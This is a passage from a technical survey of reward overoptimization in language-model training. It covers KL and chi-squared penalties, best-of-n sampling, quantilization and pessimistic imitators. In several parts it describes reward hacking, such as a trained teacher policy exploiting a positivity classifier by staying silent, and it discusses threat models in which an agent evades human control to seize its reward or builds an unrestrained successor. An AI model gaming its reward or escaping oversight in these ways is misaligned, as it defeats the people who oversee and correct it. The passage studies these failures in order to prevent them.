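The top-scoring responses were more accurate overall in 59 of the 65 pairs. They were less accurate in the other six, all of which involved the same programming task. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points with each of two 7-billion-parameter reward models, Starling and InternLM2, and by about 8 points with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. So a bad tail is uncommon, but a larger reward model doesn't necessarily avoid it.

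These results also cast doubt on tests that look only at scores. Gui and colleagues compared ways to predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of top-scoring responses reached 0.98 and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses reached 0.97, but the spread of the highest scores reached only 0.36. A Starling model with 7 billion parameters had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, yet a Starling model of that size was among the six failures. The shape of its score distribution alone might not have revealed the problem.

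No finite sample can show that the tail of the reward errors is safe. In one of the simulations, the errors had a heavy tail that was apparent only far from the centre, and best-of-n was still improving at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually get worse. A policy trained for a long time can reach rarer responses than any such test includes.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated reward tails for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found both light and heavy tails. But they scaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to the maximum. Their heavy tails therefore do not show that reward models make the extreme errors that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

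### A stricter divergence

KL divergence charges so little for extreme errors because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio of policy to reference model. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖ρ) = the average of (π(y) / ρ(y) − 1)², over responses y that the reference model produces

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show how this divergence limits reward. The argument has four steps.

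1. The policy's gain in average reward is the sum of (π(y) − ρ(y)) · r(y) over all responses.
2. The probabilities in π and ρ both sum to one, so subtracting the reference model's average reward, m, from every r(y) changes nothing.
3. Each term of the sum is then the product of (π(y) − ρ(y)) / √ρ(y) and √ρ(y) · (r(y) − m).
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products is at most the square root of the sum of the squared first factors, times the square root of the sum of the squared second factors. The first sum is χ², and the second is the variance of the reward under the reference model.

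Therefore

gain in reward ≤ √(χ²(π‖ρ) · variance of the reward)

In the example with a tail of 1/t², the policy raises the probability of errors above t from 1/t² to 5/t. The χ² divergence is about (5/t)² / (1/t²) = 25, however large t is, so using rarer errors no longer lets the policy achieve the gain of 10 with a smaller divergence.

The variance in this example is infinite, however, so the inequality sets no limit on the gain. A policy could gain more than 10 at the same χ² divergence of 25 by spreading its extra probability over errors of many sizes, but the maximum gain grows slowly with the largest possible error. It is about 24 if errors stop at a million and about 36 if they stop at a trillion.

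If the tails are heavy enough, a model can also raise its expected reward with very little χ² divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t^1.5. Adding 10 to the expected reward by favoring outputs with errors above t then takes a χ² divergence of about 0.3 at t = 1,000 and 0.01 at t = 1,000,000. With a lighter tail of 1/t³, it takes about 44,000 at t = 1,000. A χ² penalty therefore protects against many heavy-tailed errors that a KL penalty does not, provided the reward has finite variance.

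### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build this idea into DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. DPO's loss contains ln z, where z is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Their method replaces ln z with z + ln z. When a response is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, this term is about 6.9 in DPO and 1,007 in the new method. The policy can therefore satisfy the same preferences with much smaller changes in probability. The method keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of the loss.

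Changing the penalty can make rare exploits much less common. In the earlier example, with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million worthless response made up almost all of the optimal policy's output. If the penalty is instead β times half the χ² divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it, the response appears only about 21 times in a million.

They also prove that, with a suitable β, a policy learned from n comparisons has a true reward at most a constant times √(C/n) below that of any alternative policy, where C is 1 plus the χ² divergence of that alternative from the reference model. With enough comparisons, the learned policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee, because responses that the data barely cover can mislead it. The result assumes a bounded true reward, and the constant grows exponentially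 with that reward's range. The best β also depends on quantities that developers do not know.

The researchers compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using two values of β and up to four passes through the data. The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
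| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods' best results are too close to say which is better, but the new method performs much better with a weak penalty and long training. At β = 0.05 its win rate still fell by 8.5 points between the first and fourth passes, so in this test it slowed the decline but did not stop it.

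A stricter penalty can also limit the benefit of a good proxy. Hsu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among up to 1,024 responses, mostly to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Weighting responses as a KL penalty implies led to overoptimization as the number of responses grew. The weighting implied by a χ² penalty avoided this, but its accuracy stopped improving early. Their own method adjusts between the two weightings based on the shape of each prompt's reward distribution, and it reached higher accuracy than the χ² weighting.

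### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound limits the gain in proxy reward, but developers want to know whether true reward improves. Laidlaw and colleagues answer this for proxies whose correlation with the true reward, measured on the reference model's behaviour, is some positive number c. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

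gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

The proof applies the same inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, whose variance is 1 − c². Suppose c is 0.8 and the policy has a χ² divergence of 1. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the proxy has risen by only 0.5, the true reward may have fallen.

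For agents that act over many steps, the divergence has to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the choice of action in each state is not enough, because small differences can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the choice of action can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

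The table shows the true reward in three simulations. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
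| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

In the glucose simulation, nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures, and the choice of divergence made little difference. In the language-model test, χ² likewise had only a small advantage. The true reward, scored by a larger reward model, was 16.37 for the reference model, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Without a penalty, it fell to 9.16. The researchers chose the coefficient for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers usually cannot do.

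The guarantee can also be too cautious to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the lower bound never rises above zero, so a developer who relied on it would keep the reference policy. The correlation c describes only the reference policy's usual behaviour, not states that policy never visits.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the bound by training against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their version subtracts the square of the gain in proxy reward from χ², because the part of the change that raises the proxy is not all risk. In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain in true reward from 0.375 to about 0.46 standard deviations. Their policies had better worst-case reward than the earlier method's in all the environments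 they tested.

They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which relies on a separate network to estimate the divergence during training. In the original implementation, this network received too little training, and policies kept visiting states that the reference policy never visited, where the penalty should have been infinite. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits, but in two of the simulations its estimates stayed low for every policy, possibly because it had missed rare events.

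## When the reference model only imitates the behaviour we trust

A small divergence shows that a policy is close to its reference model, but developers rarely trust the reference model for its own sake. They trust people, such as the professionals who write demonstrations, to avoid certain bad outcomes, and train the reference model to predict what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still do things those people would never do.

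### Close to the model, far from the people

Their simplest example amounts to comparing coins. Suppose the trusted coin always lands tails, and a reference model that imitates it gives heads a probability of 1%. The imitation is good, since the KL divergence of the trusted coin from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from it. But its KL divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes produces heads, which the trusted coin never does.

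Reinforcement learning can make this much worse. If heads means deleting a customer's records, a policy that deletes them half the time has a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the reference model.

Next-token training can leave the reference model with a little probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take. This is because it minimises the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the model's, which is an average over what the people do. The loss rises a lot if the model rules out something they do, but hardly at all if it leaves a little probability on something they never do. The KL penalty in fine-tuning averages over what the policy does, so the more of this leftover probability a bad action has, the less the policy is penalised for taking it.

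An imitator on its own is less worrying, since it rarely takes the actions that the people it imitates wouldn't take, even though it gives them some probability. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would pose a risk of extinction. Reinforcement learning is more worrying because it searches those unlikely actions for whatever earns a high reward.

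### A one-time cost for a permanent switch

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the people behave. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule then moves weight towards programs that predict well. No computer can run this predictor, but it is a standard mathematical model of very careful, open-minded reasoning.

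The theorem also requires an unprecedented event, E, that a short program can recognise, such as the start of 2040. The argument has five steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the people. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts a plan with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program needs extra code to recognise E, calculate the reward, and search for a plan that is close enough to the maximum. If this code is Δ bits long, the second program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
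3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has a partner of this kind. When E first happens, the partners together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the plan gives it. The KL divergence of the plan from the predictor is at most Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit with natural logarithms.)

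This limit does not depend on how long the plan continues. Once the people appear to have switched, the predictor assigns high probability to more of the same, so later steps add little to the divergence. KL divergence adds up over time, so a policy that copies the predictor until E happens can still use all the divergence it is allowed.

Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small, consisting of the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even compact code can take hundreds of bits. If it takes 500 bits, the theorem's upper bound on the divergence needed for the switch is about 350 nats, so the theorem does not show that a policy could switch within a lifetime allowance of 10 or 20 nats. The danger is clearer for an agent whose allowance grows with each token. At 0.01 nats per token, the allowance reaches 350 nats after 35,000 tokens.

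The theorem also does not show that the plan would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it would be, because they have in mind agents that could get the highest reward permanently only by evading human control and setting the reward themselves. If the reward were right, switching to the plan would be an improvement.

### Why more data hardly helps

More data makes the predictor a better imitator in familiar situations, but that doesn't make a larger KL budget safe, because the third step of the argument holds for any amount of data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented.

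Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come, measured by the length of the shortest program that recognises it, grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even ln(ln t), which is only about 5.2 when t is 10⁸⁰, eventually overtakes it. The proof uses the arrival of time step T as the event. Numbers such as a billion or 10¹⁰⁰ have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event still to come.

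That milestone may be very far off, though, and an agent with a limited lifetime might never reach it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Their experiment tests part of this argument on a real language model. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, wrote the student's lines in a conversation with a teacher. The policy, which wrote the teacher's lines, was a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. Mixtral itself was the reference model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

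The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. When the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty had little effect. When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the policy never started to improve. If most of the penalty comes once, when the policy switches strategies, that would help explain the difficulty, because reward keeps accumulating after the switch and the penalty hardly does.

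They replaced the penalty with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixed the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that gave that divergence. The budget rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

The policy learned to say nothing. When the student also replied with nothing, the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 and used very few tokens. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the policy used much of it at the start to establish mutual silence, which then continued with little further divergence. It also diverged once to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make the spacing change or guarantee empty replies,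 but it still used nearly the whole allowance to move towards silence, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. The table gives the share of comparisons that the teacher with the smaller budget won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
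|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 5 points or less. The researchers ran the experiment three times at 20 nats and four times at 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense in a study of what strong optimisation does, but the 10-nat figures therefore describe only the runs where optimisation worked well.

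Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But they are guessing about Mixtral's training data, which may well include broken transcripts with empty lines. If it does, silence could be an exploit that the reference model learned from its data rather than one it merely failed to rule out.

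The experiment also only partly matches the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the policy did not wait for an unprecedented event. Silence is itself a simple behaviour, whereas the theorem's plan is simple because a short program can search for the highest reward. Still, the policy redirected a general-purpose predictor towards simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small initial divergence from the reference model. The harm was modest, since this was one artificial task in which the teacher would probably have seemed condescending.

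### Total KL and KL per token

The researchers then trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average KL divergence allowed per token, the policies didn't behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer episode leaves more time after the switch.

A KL budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens led to much more reliable silence than one of 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both allow about 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence. Over 10,000 tokens, an average of 0.04 nats per token adds up to 400 nats, which is enough for the policy to always do something that the reference model would do once in about 10¹⁷⁴ episodes.

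A hard limit on total divergence from the reference model does prevent the policy from regularly doing things that would exceed that limit. But the reference model's probabilities determine how much divergence each behaviour adds, and something the trusted people would never do may add only a little.

### Other ways to measure distance

A limit on total variation distance would work less well than a limit on KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the plan with the highest reward, even if the reference model gives that plan no probability at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward. This is true even when the reference model imitates the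 people perfectly. A KL limit would at least rule out anything to which a perfect imitator gave zero probability.

The chi-squared divergence, which they do not discuss, would penalise switching much more heavily. Suppose the reference model gives a plan a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Always following the plan gives a KL divergence of about 14 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Following it 1% of the time gives a chi-squared divergence of only about 100. A strict chi-squared limit could therefore keep such switches rare, but it would still limit distance from the imitator.

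### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead, using a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, whereas the pessimistic one gives each action the lowest probability that any serious hypothesis gives it.

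The imitator ranks hypotheses by their current weight to decide which are serious. A hypothesis counts as serious if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number the developers choose. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person what to do.

For example, suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 40%, and asks for help the other 10%. After an unprecedented event, one serious hypothesis might predict normal behaviour while another predicts a switch to the plan with the highest reward. If no action is possible under both hypotheses, the imitator always asks for help.

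The guarantee requires the true description of the people to be among the hypotheses, with some starting weight w. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true description always remains a serious hypothesis. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a KL budget that limits the first also limits the second. If the people would never take an action, a policy within the budget won't take it either. Cohen and colleagues summarise this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

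*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same property to estimate danger. If the truth is among the serious hypotheses, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability that any of them gives.

### What asking for help would cost

Someone has to answer the imitator's requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability that the imitator asks at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. Requests must therefore become rarer, but they need not stop.

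In a small simulation, their imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help about 487 times on average while making roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. But the theorem's upper limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, so it gives developers almost no indication of how often a real system would ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also offer no general way to choose α, which depends on the unknown starting weight of the true hypothesis.

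Long responses would be another difficulty. Suppose the serious hypotheses disagree just enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token. A policy that never asks for help must have a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, at each token. Over a 500-token response, this would add up to about 5 nats, half of a 10-nat budget, before any changes to raise the reward.

The method might also prevent an AI from doing better than people. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that normal behaviour may extend to new situations about as well as reward does. The first reader answers that it could make sense to reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it looked nothing like what a person would do. Cohen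 and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect their approach to allow an AI to perform somewhat better than humans, but not as well as an unrestricted system could.

In the discussion, a reader further suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the output as well as to its tokens, but notes that this would need testing. A conversation in which nobody speaks might incur little penalty token by token and still have a very unusual summary.

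### Approximations and successors

Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a start. But they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think it covers all plausible hypotheses.

Earlier work on simulated robots supports their caution. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that neural networks trained to imitate experts became more confident in situations far from the demonstrations, where they should have become less confident. Ensembles did not fully prevent this. If every model in an ensemble is confident about the same wrong action, the ensemble will not trigger a request for help.

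These networks predicted continuous movements, so language models may behave differently. But the result casts doubt on whether real networks are as uncertain in new situations as the ideal predictor, whose uncertainty keeps the KL penalty for switching small. An overconfident reference model causes a different problem, because the KL penalty then pulls the policy towards bad predictions. In a simulated door-opening task, policies with overconfident reference models succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a reference model that became more uncertain further from the demonstrations, success was close to 100%.

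Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present a related method that can run on existing models. Given k models, the algorithm draws a response from one of them at random. It accepts the response with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects R responses in a row, it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and developers do not need to know which models those are. With two models and s = 1, the algorithm never accepts a response that either model gives zero probability.

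The main obstacle is that even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long response, so the algorithm could decline to answer most of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also reports that the method becomes much less secure when an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes them. Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial distributions and image generation, but did not test it as a reference for reinforcement learning.

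In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent pessimistic about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After an unprecedented event, its ideal predictor cannot rule out programs in which every later reward is −L, just as it could not rule out the switching programs in the earlier theorem. This lowers the agent's expected reward, and if it reaches −1, a trusted mentor takes over.

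Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does, provided L is at least

2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and their upper limit on the expected number of safety interventions grows in proportion to L. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time.

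This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It avoids harmless new events along with harmful ones, so if an achievement is beyond every mentor, the agent may never reach it. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

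## Quantilization and best-of-n sampling

A KL budget lets a policy make a rare output millions of times more likely, as long as the policy still rarely produces it. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in "Quantilizers", instead limits the increase for each output. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces quantilization with the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the reference model imitates human traders, it rarely proposes a strategy that would crash the market. A quantilizer can propose such strategies more often, but by at most a known factor.

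### The guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition of a quantilizer. Here ρ(y) is the reference model's probability of an output y, and π(y) is the quantilizer's. The cutoff is the proxy reward at which the top fraction q begins. If no two outputs have the same proxy reward, the guarantee follows in five steps.

1. Above the cutoff, π(y) = ρ(y) / q.
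2. Below the cutoff, π(y) = 0.
3. The output at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. The outputs at or above the cutoff have a total reference probability of at least q, so dividing them all by q would give a total of at least one. The remainder therefore cannot exceed ρ(y) / q.
4. So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference model.
5. Let h(y) be the harm that an output does, which is never below zero. Expected harm is the sum of π(y) · h(y), and this is at most 1/q times the sum of ρ(y) · h(y), the reference model's expected harm.

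With q = 0.01, something harmful that the reference model does once in a million times can happen at most once in 10,000.

The proof uses the proxy reward only to rank outputs, so it holds for any reward error, including the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty fail. A harmful output with a proxy reward of a trillion gets no more probability than one that barely makes the top 1%. Harm reaches the bound, a 100-fold increase, only if every harmful output is in the top 1%, and it does not increase if harm is unrelated to the proxy reward.

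Taylor also proved that quantilization gives the highest average proxy reward for a given cap on how much more likely any output can become. If the cap is 100 times, the best policy raises the top-ranked output to its cap, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee against hidden harm depends on the largest ratio between an output's probability under the policy and under the reference model, because all the harm might come from that output.

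Lowering q has diminishing returns. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the top 10% of outputs average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Each of these tenfold reductions in q multiplies the permitted harm by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer has little advantage over its reference model, because it becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. That seems too strong as a general rule, since harm need not rise with proxy reward, but the guarantee does not rule out that it will.

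The fifth step also assumes that harm is never negative. Carey considers what happens when the proxy leaves out something good. For example, a reference model might usually include safety warnings, while a proxy that rewards brevity favours responses without them. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the reference model has any guarantee. If its value has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the reference model or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

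### Several steps and many copies

Suppose a harmful plan takes three decisions, and the reference model makes the necessary choice once in 100 times at each. It completes the plan once in a million runs. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each decision can make each choice up to 100 times more likely. If the harmful choices score best, it could make all three every time, which makes the plan a million times more likely. A quantilizer that ranks complete three-step plans and samples from the top 1% can make the harmful plan at most 100 times more likely, so it happens at most once in 10,000 runs.

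For a language model, this rules out quantilizing token by token. Even q = 0.5 at each token would allow a 20-token sequence to become about a million times more likely than under the reference model. A chatbot can easily avoid this compounding by writing several complete responses and discarding most of them. An agent that acts in the world can't try 100 plans and undo 99, so it would have to predict the results of each plan before starting.

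The same multiplication occurs when many outputs take effect together. For example, 50 copies of a trading agent might each have a 1% chance of selling a particular share on a given day. One sale is harmless, but 50 at once would crash the price. If the copies act independently, the reference model causes a crash once in 10¹⁰⁰ days. After quantilization with q = 0.01, all 50 might sell every day. Each copy's chance of selling has risen by no more than the permitted factor of 100, but the guarantee covers only harm that a single output does by itself.

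The guarantee also gives no protection when the reference model produces harmful outputs at a rate of q or more. If 1% of its outputs do harm and q is 0.01, every output of the quantilizer might do harm. In the earlier coin example, the trusted coin never lands heads, but the model that imitates it gives heads 1% of the time. A quantilizer built on that model with the same q could produce heads every time.

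### Best-of-n has the same kind of cap

Nobody can rank every possible response, but there is a simple way to approximate a quantilizer. Draw m responses from the reference model and choose at random among the k with the highest proxy reward. A particular response y appears m · ρ(y) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of being the choice. Therefore

π(y) ≤ (m / k) · ρ(y)

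Picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 responses sampled from the reference model makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it was under that model, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Best-of-n sampling picks the single best of n responses, so its cap is n, and its expected harm is at most n times the reference model's.

Best-of-100 differs from a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which always samples from the top 1% of the reference model's outputs. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples is in that top 1%, so best-of-100 returns a lower-ranked output. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-100's average reward is 2.51 standard deviations above the reference model's mean, slightly below the quantilizer's 2.67.

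Best-of-n also has a known KL divergence from the reference model. Replace each response's reward with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1 that gives its rank among the reference model's responses to the prompt. Under the reference model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n percentiles is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the probability ratio of best-of-n to the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) · ln u over the responses that best-of-n chooses. The average of ln u for those responses is −1/n, which gives

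KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. The calculation assumes no single response is common. If some are, the true divergence is smaller.

### Overoptimization under the cap

Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n with the same gold reward model they used for reinforcement learning. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β_bon · d)

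As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β_bon are fitted to the results. The gold reward peaks at d = α / (2 · β_bon) and returns to the reference model's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β_bon, the reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and returns to the reference model's level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

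The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then tried up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they chose the formula before seeing the new results.

A cap on probability ratios does not prevent this decline, because overoptimization doesn't require any response to become enormously more likely. If 1% of the reference model's responses are mediocre but have the highest proxy scores, best-of-100 will choose one of them about 63% of the time. The guarantee on harm still holds and is useful against rare disasters, but it puts almost no useful limit on a decline in ordinary quality. Suppose true reward cannot exceed 10 and the reference model averages 8. If we count the shortfall of 2 as harm, best-of-100 is guaranteed only to have an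 average shortfall of at most 200.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. They also point out that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while keeping KL divergence low.

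Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, if true reward is bounded, its average has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees true reward rise and then fall therefore knows that more samples will not help. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses examples with both proxy and true rewards to find the best n. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses among the n samples at random but favours those with higher scores. This version has the same n-fold cap, because it too can only choose a response it has drawn.

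Theoretical results also depend on how performance is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate, which is how often their responses win pairwise comparisons, instead of by average true reward. Even by this measure, best-of-n can exploit the proxy. They propose a variant that provably removes this problem while keeping the best achievable statistical performance, and they prove that some earlier alternatives to best-of-n do worse on win rate.

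### When harder selection gains nothing

Kwa and colleagues use two further theorems to show what happens to true reward as selection becomes extreme. Selecting every response with a proxy reward above a threshold t is quantilization, with q equal to the share of responses above t. As before, the proxy reward is the true reward V plus an error X. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

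- Theorem 5. Suppose X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than before: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Suppose also that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. Then, as t increases, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the reference model's average.
- Theorem 6. Suppose V has no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, approaches zero as t increases. Then the average true reward of the selected responses rises without limit.

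Normal errors satisfy the condition in Theorem 6. Theorem 5 holds because a huge proxy reward can come from either a huge error or a huge true reward. When errors have a much heavier tail than true rewards, a huge error is far more likely, and the true reward is then that of an ordinary draw from the reference model.

For example, let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares errors that exceed t with probability 1/t² (for t ≥ 1) to normal errors of variance 1.

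| Share of responses selected | Cap on harm | Average true reward, 1/t² errors | Average true reward, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 6-fold | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 0.02 | 2.80 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, harder selection eventually removes nearly all the benefit while the cap on harm keeps rising, although the cap still holds at every threshold. A quantilizer can therefore be useless without being dangerous. It can also be useful on average and still allow a rare harm to become 10,000 times as common.

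### Quantilization in theory and in games

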